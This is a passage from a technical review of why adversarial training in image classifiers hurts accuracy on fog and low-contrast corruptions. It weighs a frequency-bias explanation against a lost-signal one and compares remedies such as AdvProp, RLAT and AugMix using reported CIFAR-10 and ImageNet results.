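P_S(w) is the part of the weights that lies in the directions in S, so a small margin along those directions means the model relies heavily on them. For an average picture in the two-feature example, adversarial training raises the margin along the high-frequency feature from 0.4 to 1.45 and lowers the margin along the low-frequency feature from 4 to 2.3.

Standard networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the margins were fairly even across frequencies, which suggests the network used patterns from the whole spectrum. ℓ2 adversarial training increased margins on all three datasets, with the largest increase at high frequencies. The two-feature example predicts the increase at high frequencies, but not the general growth in margins.

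Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then moved the strong patterns to different frequencies. They took the discrete cosine transform of every picture, reversed the order of the frequencies so that the lowest became the highest, and transformed the result back into an image. This "flip" discards no information and leaves all ℓ2 distances between pictures unchanged. Networks trained from scratch on flipped pictures still did well. For example, DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, reached 91.2% accuracy on flipped CIFAR-10, compared with 93.0% on the original.

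On MNIST and ImageNet, flipping the pictures also roughly flipped the margins of standard networks. Adversarial training on flipped MNIST and flipped CIFAR-10 flipped the margins too, so that the largest were now at low frequencies, where the faint patterns had gone. Adversarial training therefore makes networks rely on whichever frequencies hold the strong patterns, rather than always on low ones.

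The flip doesn't fully isolate strength, because it also moves a pattern's other properties, including how well it predicts the label. Frequency itself may also matter. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained DenseNet's accuracy under attack fell from 54.9% on ordinary pictures to 42.3% on flipped ones, although the team didn't tune the training for flipped pictures. On MNIST, the change was under two percentage points for both networks tested.

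In a second experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used artificial data to vary only a feature's strength. Each data point had 100 coordinates. One feature separated the two classes with a straight boundary, and a second, much larger one separated them only in alternating stripes. The remaining coordinates were noise. The researchers kept the striped feature at size 20 and varied the size of the straight-boundary feature. When that size was below 0.2, the network almost ignored the straight-boundary feature and learned the stripes. Above 0.5, the network switched abruptly to the straight-boundary feature. Test accuracy was 100% in both cases.

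The experiment shows that making a useful feature slightly fainter can lead a network to stop using it entirely, whereas the linear classifier above only reduces the feature's weight. These networks had ordinary training, so the experiment doesn't test adversarial training directly, but an attack that slightly shrinks a faint pattern during training could have the same effect.

Throughout adversarial training on ordinary CIFAR-10, the perturbations had most of their energy at low frequencies and hardly any at high ones, yet the margins grew most at high frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues take this as evidence that moving the training pictures in one direction can make a network insensitive in others. A simpler possible explanation, which fits the argument above, is that an attack puts most of its energy into the features the classifier weights most. In the two-feature example with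 ε = 1, the best weights are about (1, 0.2), and 96% of the attack's energy goes into the low feature. The high feature receives little because the classifier already depends on it so little.

Some sensitivity to high frequencies may not help a network classify images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that networks are nearly insensitive to directions that don't help to separate the classes, but they trained their networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method of updating weights. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (2023) reports that networks trained with two popular alternatives, Adam and RMSProp, also become sensitive to frequencies that are irrelevant to the training loss. Their accuracy drops sharply when noise corrupts those frequencies. Adversarial training would discourage this sensitivity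 too, because the term ε‖w‖ penalises every weight, whether or not it is useful.

### What robust networks retain

Measurements inside networks also suggest that adversarial training favours broad patterns. In *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022) trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tracked the strength of the average level of its first layer's output, divided by the strength of the variation around that level. The ratio began at about 1 with either kind of training and rose to 2.03 with standard training and 6.36 with adversarial training. This measure is narrow because it counts only the average level as low-frequency, but the first layer's filters were also smoother in the adversarially trained network.

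Removing three quarters of the frequencies from clean test images lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only 2.5 points, much as in the earlier filtering experiment. On attacked images, the same filter raised accuracy from 43.1% to 46.1%, so the high frequencies in those images reduced the network's accuracy on balance.

Huang, Tao and colleagues instead attribute the bias to the order in which networks learn. Networks tend to learn low frequencies first and fine detail later, and because the pictures change at every step of adversarial training, the network may never learn the detail. They tested this by varying the batch size (the number of pictures per update), reasoning that smaller batches mean more frequent changes. Accuracy under attack rose from 42.9% with batches of 512 to 44.3% with 128, then fell to 41.7% with 32. Clean accuracy rose and fell in the same way,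 so the result looks more like an ordinary effect of batch size than support for the explanation. The explanation also fits poorly with the flipped pictures, where adversarial training should have favoured low frequencies too if networks always learned them first. It could still hold if networks learn the strongest patterns first, but then it also depends on strength.

*Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) argues that adversarially trained networks lose useful information by underusing fine detail, and proposes a way to restore some of it.

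### Training against attacks at chosen frequencies

If adversarial training works by making certain patterns unreliable, the training attack's frequencies should matter. In the two-feature example, an attack of size 0.2 on only the high feature makes that feature worthless, and the best weights become (1, 0). The low shift then produces a 31% error rate, higher than after ordinary adversarial training. An attack of the same size on only the low feature hardly changes the weights, which become about (1, 11).

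Maiya and colleagues trained real networks in this way, restricting the attack to one of four frequency bands or to a single frequency. For the single-frequency experiment, they trained 64 networks per dataset and attacked each one at every frequency. Networks resisted attacks at the frequency used in their training. Those trained at middle or high frequencies also resisted attacks over a fairly broad range of other frequencies, while those trained at low frequencies resisted attacks over a narrower range. We would expect this if a network can stop using faint patterns as a group but must keep using the strong ones.

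They also varied the balance between the two halves of the spectrum. Each step of the attack combined a low-frequency and a high-frequency part:

$$\delta=\lambda\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla L_{\text{low}})+(1-\lambda)\,\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla L_{\text{high}})$$

Here α is the step size, and each gradient of the loss contains only low or only high frequencies. The split is imperfect because taking the sign spreads some energy into other frequencies. A value of λ near 1 puts most of the attack at low frequencies.

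On Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet, raising λ generally made networks more robust to attack and less accurate on clean images, although robustness on ImageNet dropped steeply at λ = 0.9. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then fell steeply. CIFAR-10 probably differs because standard networks trained on it rely heavily on high frequencies. If the training attack doesn't change those frequencies, the network can keep using the faint patterns there, and an unrestricted attack can exploit them.

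The results for clean accuracy are consistent with this explanation. In a related experiment, training against an attack weighted towards high frequencies gave better clean accuracy than training against one weighted towards low frequencies on every dataset except CIFAR-10, where losing fine detail should reduce accuracy the most. Maiya and colleagues didn't test common corruptions, so their results don't show how the choice of frequencies affects accuracy on fog.

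Studies disagree about how much ordinary adversarial training protects against low-frequency perturbations. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) attacked the leading defences from a 2017 ImageNet competition. They found the defences based on adversarial training roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended networks. The perturbations were visible at the competition's limit of 16/255. Maiya and colleagues, using their own networks and a radius of 4/255, found that adversarial training improved robustness at all frequencies. The difference in networks or in attack strength could explain the disagreement.

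### Low-frequency reliance without adversarial training

If a pattern's strength is what matters, forcing a network to use low frequencies shouldn't be enough to make it robust, because some low-frequency patterns are faint too. In *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021) trained networks on clean pictures with an added penalty that grew with the difference between the network's outputs for a picture and for a low-pass filtered copy. This pushed the network to rely on what the two pictures had in common.

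Accuracy under a PGD attack with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03 was zero for every filter width on CIFAR-10, and also zero on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, it was 41% with the best filter and zero with another. Bernhard and colleagues point out that the useful information in SVHN is mostly at low frequencies, and that standard SVHN networks are already insensitive to high-frequency noise. The CIFAR-10 result agrees with the earlier one, in which PGD fooled a network trained on low-pass-filtered images almost every time.

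Adding the penalty to adversarial training improved accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but the gain was not specific to low frequencies. Adversarial training alone gave 84% accuracy on clean pictures and 55% under attack. The low-pass penalty raised accuracy under attack to 56–60% but lowered clean accuracy to 79–82%. A penalty that used high-pass copies also reached 60% under attack in its best setting, with clean accuracy still at 84%. Part of the benefit may come from making the network's outputs agree on two versions of the same picture.

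In *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*, Bu, Huang and Cui (2023) added a module to the network that filters its intermediate outputs and gives low frequencies at least as much weight as high ones. With an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, rose from 47.4% to 49.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 85.1% to 82.9%. With a Wide ResNet, accuracy under attack rose by only 0.4 points. The gains may be small because adversarial training had already moved most of the weight to strong patterns.

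Relying too heavily on low frequencies can also do harm. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) compared many ImageNet networks and found that robustness to attacks rose with low-frequency bias up to a point, then declined. Accuracy on clean pictures and robustness to changes other than attacks tended to fall as the bias increased.

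## Where does the frequency explanation fall short?

The frequency explanation works well for noise and blur but less well for low-frequency corruptions, where adversarial training does the most damage. Training on noise with the same frequencies as fog makes a network worse on fog. Brightening a picture is as large a change as fog and lower in frequency, yet it does almost no extra harm. Lowering contrast weakens every pattern in the picture equally, so it doesn't add a pattern of any frequency.

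### Training on noise that matches fog

If a network fails on fog because it is sensitive to low-frequency changes, training on low-frequency noise should help. Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training a network on images with added "fog noise", which has the same average spectrum as fog. To make the noise, they measured how strongly fog typically changes each frequency, gave a wave at each frequency a random Gaussian amplitude of that strength, and added the waves together. They then tested the network on the benchmark's fog. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

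| Fog severity | Standard | Trained on fog noise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1 | 90.9 | −5.2 |
| 2 | 94.8 | 87.3 | −7.6 |
| 3 | 94.0 | 81.2 | −12.8 |
| 4 | 90.7 | 71.8 | −19.0 |
| 5 | 74.3 | 46.3 | −28.0 |

The network's Fourier heat map showed that the training made it more robust to single low-frequency waves. But its average accuracy on fog fell from 90.0% to 75.5%, not far above the 71.9% of the network trained on ordinary Gaussian noise. Lower clean accuracy could explain most of the gap at severity 1, where fog barely affects the standard network, but it could hardly explain a gap of 28 points.

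This result weakens the explanation based on the heat maps. The adversarially trained network made more errors than the standard one on the lowest-frequency waves, which seemed to explain its poor accuracy on fog. But the network trained on fog noise is more robust to such waves and still does badly on fog, so a network can lose accuracy on fog without being weak against low-frequency waves.

Yin and colleagues argue that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies, which carry fine detail, more easily than low ones, which carry broad shading. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, and accuracy drops much faster when a filter removes those than when it removes high ones.

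The reply explains why training on fog noise might not help, but not why it does so much harm. A network that learned nothing from the noise should do about as well on fog as before. One that learned to ignore low frequencies should do better, or at least not much worse, since the CIFAR-10 network trained with a high-pass filter on its inputs lost little accuracy on fog.

The filtering evidence in the reply also comes from ImageNet, while the fog-noise experiment used CIFAR-10. Maiya and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks lose much less accuracy than ImageNet networks when low frequencies are removed. The asymmetry is probably real, but it seems weakest on CIFAR-10, where Yin and colleagues rely on it.

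### What an average spectrum leaves out

Fog and fog noise have the same average spectrum but affect a picture differently. An average spectrum records only how strong the change is at each frequency, not where the peaks of each wave fall (the phase), how the waves combine into shapes, or how the change relates to the picture underneath.

The row of pixels used earlier (0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2) shows why the last of these matters. It contains 0.2 of the slow pattern and 0.1 of the fast one. Halving the contrast removes 0.1 of the slow pattern and 0.05 of the fast one. Random noise could change the patterns by these same amounts, but with an equal chance of adding or subtracting each. This noise would have the same spectrum as the contrast change, but half the time it would raise the slow pattern from 0.2 to 0.3. On average, it would increase the slow pattern's energy from 0.16 to 0.20, while the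 contrast change always cuts it to 0.04.

In general, if x is a picture with its mean removed and δ is a change with no effect on the mean, the energy of the result is

$$\|x+\delta\|^2=\|x\|^2+\|\delta\|^2+2\,x\cdot\delta$$

The spectra of the picture and the change determine the first two terms, but not the third. The third term averages to zero for noise drawn independently of the picture and is negative for a change that weakens the picture.

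Fog includes both kinds of change. It adds a cloud, which doesn't depend on the picture, and it fades the picture by an amount that does. In YAMLE's copy of the benchmark code, a routine makes the cloud by setting the middle of each square to the average of its corners plus a random amount, then repeating this on smaller squares. Fog noise matches the combined size of the two changes at each frequency but doesn't fade the picture, so training on it doesn't expose a network to faded pictures.

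Tan, Kawamoto and Kera (2022) found in *Adversarial amplitude swap towards robust image classifiers* that phase also matters in adversarial attacks. They split clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images into amplitudes (the strengths of the waves) and phases, then swapped them. The PGD attack raised a standard ResNet-18's error rate from 5.2% to 99.9%. The error rate was 37.8% on images with attacked amplitudes and clean phases, and 76.4% on images with attacked phases and clean amplitudes, so amplitudes alone account for less than half of the attack's effect. This experiment swapped the spectra of whole images, whereas Yin and colleagues averaged the spectra of changes, but in both cases the amplitudes leave out much of what affects the network.

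### Brightness and frost

Brightness is harder for the frequency explanation to account for than fog noise, because it involves no new training. Brightening an image mainly raises its average level, which is its lowest-frequency component. If adversarially trained networks were vulnerable to low-frequency changes in general, brightness should harm them at least as much as fog does.

The table uses figures from Kireev and colleagues to compare the sizes of several CIFAR-10-C corruptions with the effect of ℓ2 adversarial training at a radius of 0.1. The perceptual distance is LPIPS, which compares a trained network's internal responses to the clean and corrupted pictures. The last column gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over severities.

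| Corruption | ℓ2 distance, severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 | Perceptual distance, severity 5 | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 2.80 | 6.71 | 9.51 | 0.39 | −12.9 |
| Fog | 2.81 | 7.18 | 10.20 | 0.33 | −11.0 |
| Brightness | 2.26 | 6.85 | 12.95 | 0.13 | −1.3 |
| Defocus blur | 0.43 | 1.61 | 2.98 | 0.15 | +3.3 |
| Frost | 6.86 | 11.39 | 10.26 | 0.27 | +6.3 |
| Frosted glass blur | 4.70 | 4.27 | 6.28 | 0.32 | +20.6 |
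| Gaussian noise | 2.19 | 4.31 | 5.34 | 0.36 | +36.3 |

Contrast, fog and brightness corruptions are about the same size in ℓ2, except at the highest severity, where brightness is the largest. Yet adversarial training lowers accuracy on brightness only about a tenth as much as on fog or contrast, and no more than it lowers clean accuracy.

The same pattern holds at the larger training radius used by Mądry and colleagues, where brightening barely lowers the network's accuracy but fog lowers it a lot.

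This also weakens the evidence for the straight line that Yin and colleagues fitted to changes in accuracy against high-frequency energy. The brightness point appears to fit the line, but it mostly reflects lower accuracy on clean images, so fog and contrast are the main evidence left at the low-frequency end.

Changes in average brightness could be a special case for the frequency explanation. Photographs vary in exposure, so any network plausibly learns to ignore overall brightness. But if so, a corruption's low frequency isn't enough to predict harm, and the explanation would also have to specify which low-frequency changes a network can ignore.

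The gain on frost is weaker evidence against the explanation. Ice crystals have sharp edges, which contain high frequencies, and frost isn't among the fifteen corruptions that Yin and colleagues tested. Frost might therefore fit their line.

Neither the ℓ2 size of a corruption nor its perceptual distance from the clean image predicts how adversarial training changes accuracy. Perceptual distance separates fog from brightness much better than ℓ2 does, but glass blur and Gaussian noise are about as far from the clean image as fog by this measure, and adversarial training raises accuracy a lot on both of them.

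### Contrast weakens every frequency equally

Low contrast counts as a low-frequency corruption only because photographs are mostly low-frequency. If m is the picture's mean and c the contrast factor, the corrupted picture and its distance from the original are

$$x'=m+c\,(x-m),\qquad \|x'-x\|=(1-c)\,\|x-m\|$$

Every wave except the flat one keeps its phase and shrinks by the same factor c, so the balance between high and low frequencies doesn't change.

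The distances that Kireev and colleagues measured fit this formula almost exactly. In the table below, the values of c at severities 1 and 5 come from YAMLE's copy of the code, and those at severities 2 to 4 are inferred from the distances.

| Severity | c | Measured distance | Distance ÷ (1 − c) | Variation left (11.2 × c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 2.80 | 11.20 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 5.60 | 11.20 | 5.6 |
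| 3 | 0.40 | 6.71 | 11.18 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 7.83 | 11.19 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 9.51 | 11.19 | 1.7 |

The constant, 11.2, is the average ℓ2 norm of a CIFAR-10 image after its mean is subtracted. Each image has 3,072 values, so a typical value lies about 0.20 from the mean on the 0–1 scale. At severity 5, that distance falls to 0.03.

Relying on low frequencies doesn't by itself explain why a network should do worse at low contrast, because lowering the contrast weakens all frequencies equally. The low-frequency patterns the network uses shrink to 15% of their strength, but so do the high-frequency patterns that a standard network also uses. A network that relied on the strongest patterns might even cope better, since those patterns remain the strongest.

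### Lost signal as a rival explanation

A different explanation, offered here as analysis, is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small differences in a picture. Lowering the contrast makes all the differences small, so the network would also ignore those it needs to classify the picture.

The linear classifier in the previous section can't show this effect, but convolutional networks can, because they usually contain units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. Suppose a network detects each pattern in the row of pixels only if the pattern's strength exceeds a threshold. A standard network might have a threshold of 0.01 (the numbers here are made up). If an attack can add as much as 0.12 to a pattern's strength, a robust network would need a threshold of about 0.12, or the attack could make it detect patterns that aren't there.

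| Contrast factor c | Slow pattern | Fast pattern | Standard network detects | Robust network detects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | both | slow only |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.075 | both | slow only |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | both | neither |
| 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.015 | both | neither |

The robust network responds only to patterns above a certain strength. At full contrast, the high-frequency pattern is too faint to reach this threshold, so the network appears biased towards low frequencies. As contrast falls, the low-frequency pattern drops below the threshold too. The same change in the network therefore causes both the apparent frequency bias and the failure at low contrast, and pattern strength matters more than frequency.

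This fits several results that the frequency explanation doesn't predict:

- Brightening shifts the whole picture but leaves most differences between pixels intact, so it should do little harm.
- Training on fog noise teaches a network to ignore low-frequency differences, and fog then weakens the ones it needs.
- Losses on contrast should grow steeply once the remaining differences approach the size that the network has learned to ignore. In Ford and colleagues' results, the adversarially trained network's accuracy falls by 10 points between severities 1 and 4, then by 21 points between severities 4 and 5.

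The numbers for contrast at severity 5 are also suggestive. The corruption leaves a variation of about 0.03 per pixel value, almost the same as the usual ℓ∞ training radius of 8/255. Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.1 trains on noise up to three times as large as that variation, and it harms performance on contrast even more than adversarial training does.

However, this comparison can't be taken literally. The adversarially trained network still classifies 55% of images correctly at severity 5, well above chance. Adversarial training trains the network to give stable answers near full-contrast pictures, not near grey ones, so it need not become insensitive to every difference of that size. A threshold equal to the training radius also can't explain why training with an ℓ2 radius of just 0.01 lowers accuracy on contrast by 4 points. For that to happen, the network would have to become less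 sensitive to changes much larger than those it trained on. It does seem to do so, since training with the same radius raises accuracy on Gaussian noise, which is hundreds of times larger than that radius, by 12.5 points.

Results for gradient regularisation are compatible with lost signal. This method penalises a network when small pixel changes would greatly alter its loss, without using attacks or added noise. Kireev and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 47.1% to 67.6%, but lowered it on fog from 88.5% to 83.1% and on contrast from 76.4% to 68.1%. Clean accuracy fell by only 1.7 points. These results don't distinguish between the explanations, though, because the penalty would also discourage a network from relying on faint, high-frequency patterns.

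### Evidence against lost signal

The closest published test doesn't support the simple version of this explanation. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained eleven ResNet-18s on each of three datasets: nine adversarially, one normally, and one on clean images but "underfit", so that its clean accuracy was as low as that of some adversarially trained networks. They then altered the test images with an operation they call saturation, which changes each pixel value v between 0 and 1 to

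$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{sign}(2v-1)\,|2v-1|^{2/p}$$

Setting p = 2 leaves the image unchanged. Higher levels push pixels towards black or white, and lower levels push them towards mid-grey. For each network, Zhang and Zhu counted only images it had classified correctly before the change, which accounts for differences in clean accuracy.

Pushing pixels towards grey reduced every network's accuracy by a similar amount. If adversarially trained networks were especially bad at detecting faint differences, they should have lost more accuracy than the others.

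The test distorts the picture as well as fading it, so it isn't quite the same as lowering contrast. At p = 1, a bright pixel of 0.9 becomes 0.82 and keeps 80% of its distance from mid-grey, while a pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.52 and keeps only 20%. Faint detail in the mid-greys almost disappears, which could hurt a standard network as badly as an adversarially trained one. The benchmark's contrast corruption shrinks all brightness differences by the same proportion, and it hurts the adversarially trained network more. At severity 5, Ford and colleagues' standard network keeps about 90% of its clean accuracy, compared with 63% for the adversarially trained one. Zhang and Zhu's result therefore weakens the lost-signal explanation but doesn't rule it out.

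When Zhang and Zhu pushed pixels towards black or white, the adversarially trained networks lost much less accuracy than the standard one. A loss of signal would explain this result, since the change enlarges faint differences. Zhang and Zhu instead conclude that adversarially trained networks rely more on shapes and contours than on texture. These networks also did better than the standard one on pictures repainted in the style of random paintings, and worse on pictures cut into patches and shuffled. But a preference for shape can't explain the loss of accuracy on faded pictures, because fading leaves contours in place.

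Lost signal alone doesn't easily explain the results on fog either. At severity 5, fog fades a picture that reaches full white to 40% of its original strength, the same factor as contrast at severity 3. If fading did most of the damage, the two corruptions should be about equally hard. In Ford and colleagues' results, the adversarially trained network scores 82.1% on contrast at severity 3 but only 44.2% on fog at severity 5, and its gap to the standard network grows from 12 points to 32. The cloud, alone or combined with fading, must therefore cause most of the harm. Fading seems to matter more for the network trained on Gaussian noise, whose gap to the standard network is already 30 points on contrast and rises only to 39 on fog. Testing the networks on clouds without fading, and on fading without clouds, would separate the two effects.

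Finally, the low-pass filter experiment favours the frequency explanation. Its networks were trained normally on filtered images, so nothing in their training made them insensitive to small differences. They still lost much more accuracy on low-contrast images than on clean ones. Relying on low frequencies evidently does some harm at low contrast, though it is unclear why.

### Why high frequencies are easier to predict

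Yin and colleagues write that the link between frequency and robustness is "strongest for high frequency corruptions". Networks can also differ greatly in which frequencies they use. Zhang and Zhu tested this with filtered images from Caltech-256, a dataset of larger photographs in 257 categories. By the same score as before, their adversarially trained network classified 71.1% of low-pass images correctly, compared with 15.8% for the standard network and 14.5% for the underfit one. On high-pass images, the adversarially trained network got 3.6%, while the other two got 16.5% and 17.6%. Lower clean accuracy doesn't cause this difference, because the underfit network scored close to the standard one.

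An average spectrum leaves out a corruption's phase, its shape and its relation to the picture, so it makes sense that it predicts better at high frequencies, where these details matter less. If a network makes little use of high frequencies, a change confined to them will do little harm whatever its details, and the spectrum is enough to predict the effect. At low frequencies, which the network does use, the missing details determine how much harm a change does. A uniform rise in brightness leaves the useful differences between parts of the picture intact, while fading weakens them and a cloud adds new ones that the network may mistake for part of the object.

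## Can the loss on fog and contrast be avoided?

Training with AutoAugment, the set of automatically chosen image transformations, makes a network more accurate on noise, fog and contrast, but doesn't defend it against attacks. Among methods that use adversarial training, AdvProp comes closest to avoiding the losses on fog and contrast. It keeps almost all of the standard network's accuracy on fog and loses about 8 points on contrast instead of 13. None of the experiments below shows a network that avoids both losses and resists a strong attack.

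### Varied augmentation

An automatic search chose AutoAugment's transformations for their effect on clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast operations, because these are also test corruptions, and trained networks with the remaining transformations. They also trained "all-but-one" networks on CIFAR-10, each with every available corruption except the one used to test it. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities.

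| Images | CIFAR-10: standard | CIFAR-10: AutoAugment | CIFAR-10: all-but-one | ImageNet: standard | ImageNet: AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 96.9 | 95.5 | 76.2 | 77.3 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 94.6 | 90.6 | 57.2 | 65.3 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 95.3 | 90.2 | 44.5 | 56.6 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 78.3 | 93.4 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 85.6 | 90.2 | 42.1 | 58.3 |
| Frosted glass blur | 56.8 | 76.2 | 85.0 | 41.9 | 50.7 |
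| Zoom blur | 80.5 | 89.9 | 94.1 | 36.6 | 34.0 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 70.7 | 93.7 | 58.3 | 68.1 |

On CIFAR-10, AutoAugment improves on the standard network for every corruption except pixelation. Its mCE is 64, compared with 100 for standard training and 108 for adversarial training. It gains 10.6 points on shot noise, less than adversarial training (15.0) or Gaussian augmentation (24.6). On ImageNet, AutoAugment gains 8 points on fog and 12 on contrast, whereas Gaussian augmentation loses 10 and 9.

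The 95.3% on contrast may not fairly measure performance on an unseen corruption, because the network may have had some practice with changes in contrast. Yin and colleagues mention removing only the brightness and contrast operations from AutoAugment, which also includes autocontrast and histogram equalisation. These two operations stretch or redistribute a picture's brightness values.

The all-but-one networks tested on fog had trained on several kinds of noise and blur, yet they did slightly better on fog than the standard network. So training on noise doesn't have to reduce accuracy on fog, at least when the training also includes other kinds of corruption. However, these networks had also trained on low contrast, and the ones tested on contrast had trained on fog. Fog and low contrast both fade the picture, so training on one probably helps with the other.

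AutoAugment doesn't search for worst-case perturbations, so there is little reason to expect it to protect a network from PGD. Yin and colleagues also found frequencies at which the AutoAugment network is less robust than the standard one. Sournac and colleagues combined AutoAugment with adversarial training, which raised average accuracy, but we can't tell from the average whether accuracy on fog and contrast recovered.

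### Separate statistics for clean and attacked images

Another approach is to keep clean images in the training set, which helps with Gaussian augmentation. Kireev and colleagues found that a network trained with noise of σ = 0.05 on every image was most accurate at about that noise level and less accurate on cleaner or noisier images. Adding stronger noise (σ = 0.1) to only half the images improved accuracy on noise, fog and contrast, but accuracy on fog and contrast stayed 10 points below the standard network's. For adversarial training, mixing in clean images made little difference to average accuracy.

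AdvProp, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2020, also mixes clean and attacked images but normalises them separately. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs by their mean and variance over a group of images. These statistics can differ between clean and attacked images, so AdvProp has separate normalisation layers for the two kinds of image and shares the rest of the network. At test time it uses only the normalisation layers for clean images.

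The next table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of the 18-layer ResNets that Kireev and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. The last column is the average accuracy over all 15 corruptions. The final row is for RLAT, a method that also perturbs the network's hidden layers.

| Training | Clean | Fog | Contrast | Gaussian noise | Glass blur | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1 | 88.5 | 76.4 | 47.1 | 56.6 | 74.6 |
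| Gaussian noise, all images | 92.5 | 71.5 | 58.4 | 87.8 | 76.0 | 80.5 |
| Gaussian noise, half the images | 93.2 | 78.7 | 66.3 | 90.8 | 79.3 | 85.0 |
| ℓ2 adversarial, radius 0.1 | 93.6 | 77.5 | 63.5 | 83.4 | 77.2 | 83.4 |
| AdvProp | 94.7 | 88.2 | 68.6 | 77.0 | 74.4 | 82.9 |
| RLAT | 93.1 | 76.7 | 62.6 | 86.0 | 80.4 | 84.1 |

AdvProp almost eliminates the loss on fog, cutting it from 11.0 points to 0.3, but it only reduces the loss on contrast from 12.9 to 7.8. This suggests that the two losses have partly different causes. AdvProp also does 6.4 points worse on Gaussian noise than ℓ2 adversarial training, and it can take up to 50% longer to train than ordinary adversarial training.

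AdvProp does not appear to be just a weaker form of adversarial training, although a smaller radius also raises accuracy on fog and lowers it on noise. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.05, ordinary adversarial training scores 76.0% on Gaussian noise, about the same as AdvProp, but it scores 80.8% on fog and 65.9% on contrast, which are 7.4 and 2.7 points lower than AdvProp's scores.

It is much less certain that AdvProp resists attacks. Kireev and colleagues ran a strong ℓ2 attack on several of their networks, but not on AdvProp. When AdvProp is in use, it normalises every picture with the set of layers that saw only clean images in training, so protection learned through the adversarial set may not carry over. Switching to the adversarial set for attacked pictures would require knowing which pictures are attacked. It might also bring back the loss on fog, which could be checked by testing one AdvProp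 network with each set.

### Perturbing hidden layers

Kireev and colleagues' own method, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), starts from the idea that pixel distance is a poor measure of how different two pictures look. LPIPS, the perceptual distance mentioned earlier, compares the outputs φ of a network's layers for the two pictures:

$$d(x,x')^2=\sum_l\alpha_l\,\|\phi_l(x)-\phi_l(x')\|_2^2$$

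The weights α set how much each layer counts. An attack limited by this distance is slow to compute, because keeping a perturbation within the limit involves repeated passes through the network. RLAT avoids this by perturbing the hidden layers directly, without requiring that any change to the pixels could produce the same effect. For each group of training images, it works as follows:

1. Set a perturbation of zero at the input and at five points inside the network.
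2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each of the six perturbations.
3. Scale each gradient to a fixed length, which is larger for layers with more values and smaller for deeper layers.
4. Run the images through the network again with all six perturbations in place, and update the weights to reduce the loss.

Training takes 1.8 hours, compared with 1.3 for ordinary adversarial training and 9.4 for Fast PAT, an earlier method based on the same distance. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rises to 84.1% and varied very little across three runs. But the improvement comes from corruptions that adversarial training already helped with, such as noise and glass blur. Accuracy on fog and contrast is nearly a point lower than with ℓ2 training.

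RLAT offers a better trade-off than a larger radius. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.2, ordinary adversarial training reaches 85.1% on Gaussian noise, slightly less than RLAT, but scores 5.2 points lower than RLAT on fog and 3.3 lower on contrast. RLAT also has better evidence of adversarial robustness than the other remedies in the table. Kireev and colleagues attacked it with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, using 100 steps and five restarts. Both RLAT and ℓ2 training were much more robust than the standard network at radii from 0.05 to 0.5. However, RLAT does not remove the losses on fog and contrast.

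### Combining adversarial training with AugMix

AugMix applies several random chains of transformations to a picture, then blends the results with each other and with the original. An optional consistency loss penalises the network when its predictions for the original and the altered versions differ. Kireev and colleagues left out transformations that overlap with the test corruptions. The table gives their accuracies in per cent.

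| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: corrupted | ImageNet-100: clean | ImageNet-100: corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix with consistency loss | 95.0 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 59.3 |
| The same with RLAT | 94.8 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 61.1 |

Kireev and colleagues break these results down by severity but not by corruption, so the results don't directly show whether fog and contrast recover. The CIFAR-10 average makes some recovery likely. If the combined network still scored 76.7% on fog and 62.6% on contrast, as RLAT does alone, the other thirteen corruptions would have to average 92.7%. RLAT alone averages 86.4% on those thirteen. An average of 92.7% would be only two points below clean accuracy, which seems implausible for a group that includes three kinds of noise and glass blur.

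The size of the recovery is unknown, and AugMix probably accounts for most of it. Adding RLAT to AugMix raises the average by only one point, and performance on fog could still fall by several points. The attack test did not include the AugMix networks, so it is unclear how much adversarial robustness the combination has.

### Changing which frequencies the network uses

If too much reliance on low frequencies causes the loss, pushing an adversarially trained network back towards high frequencies should reduce it. Chan and colleagues did this with a penalty, but it recovered only part of the loss. The network remained 19 points below their standard network on fog and 24 below on contrast, and its mCE worsened from 124 to 128.

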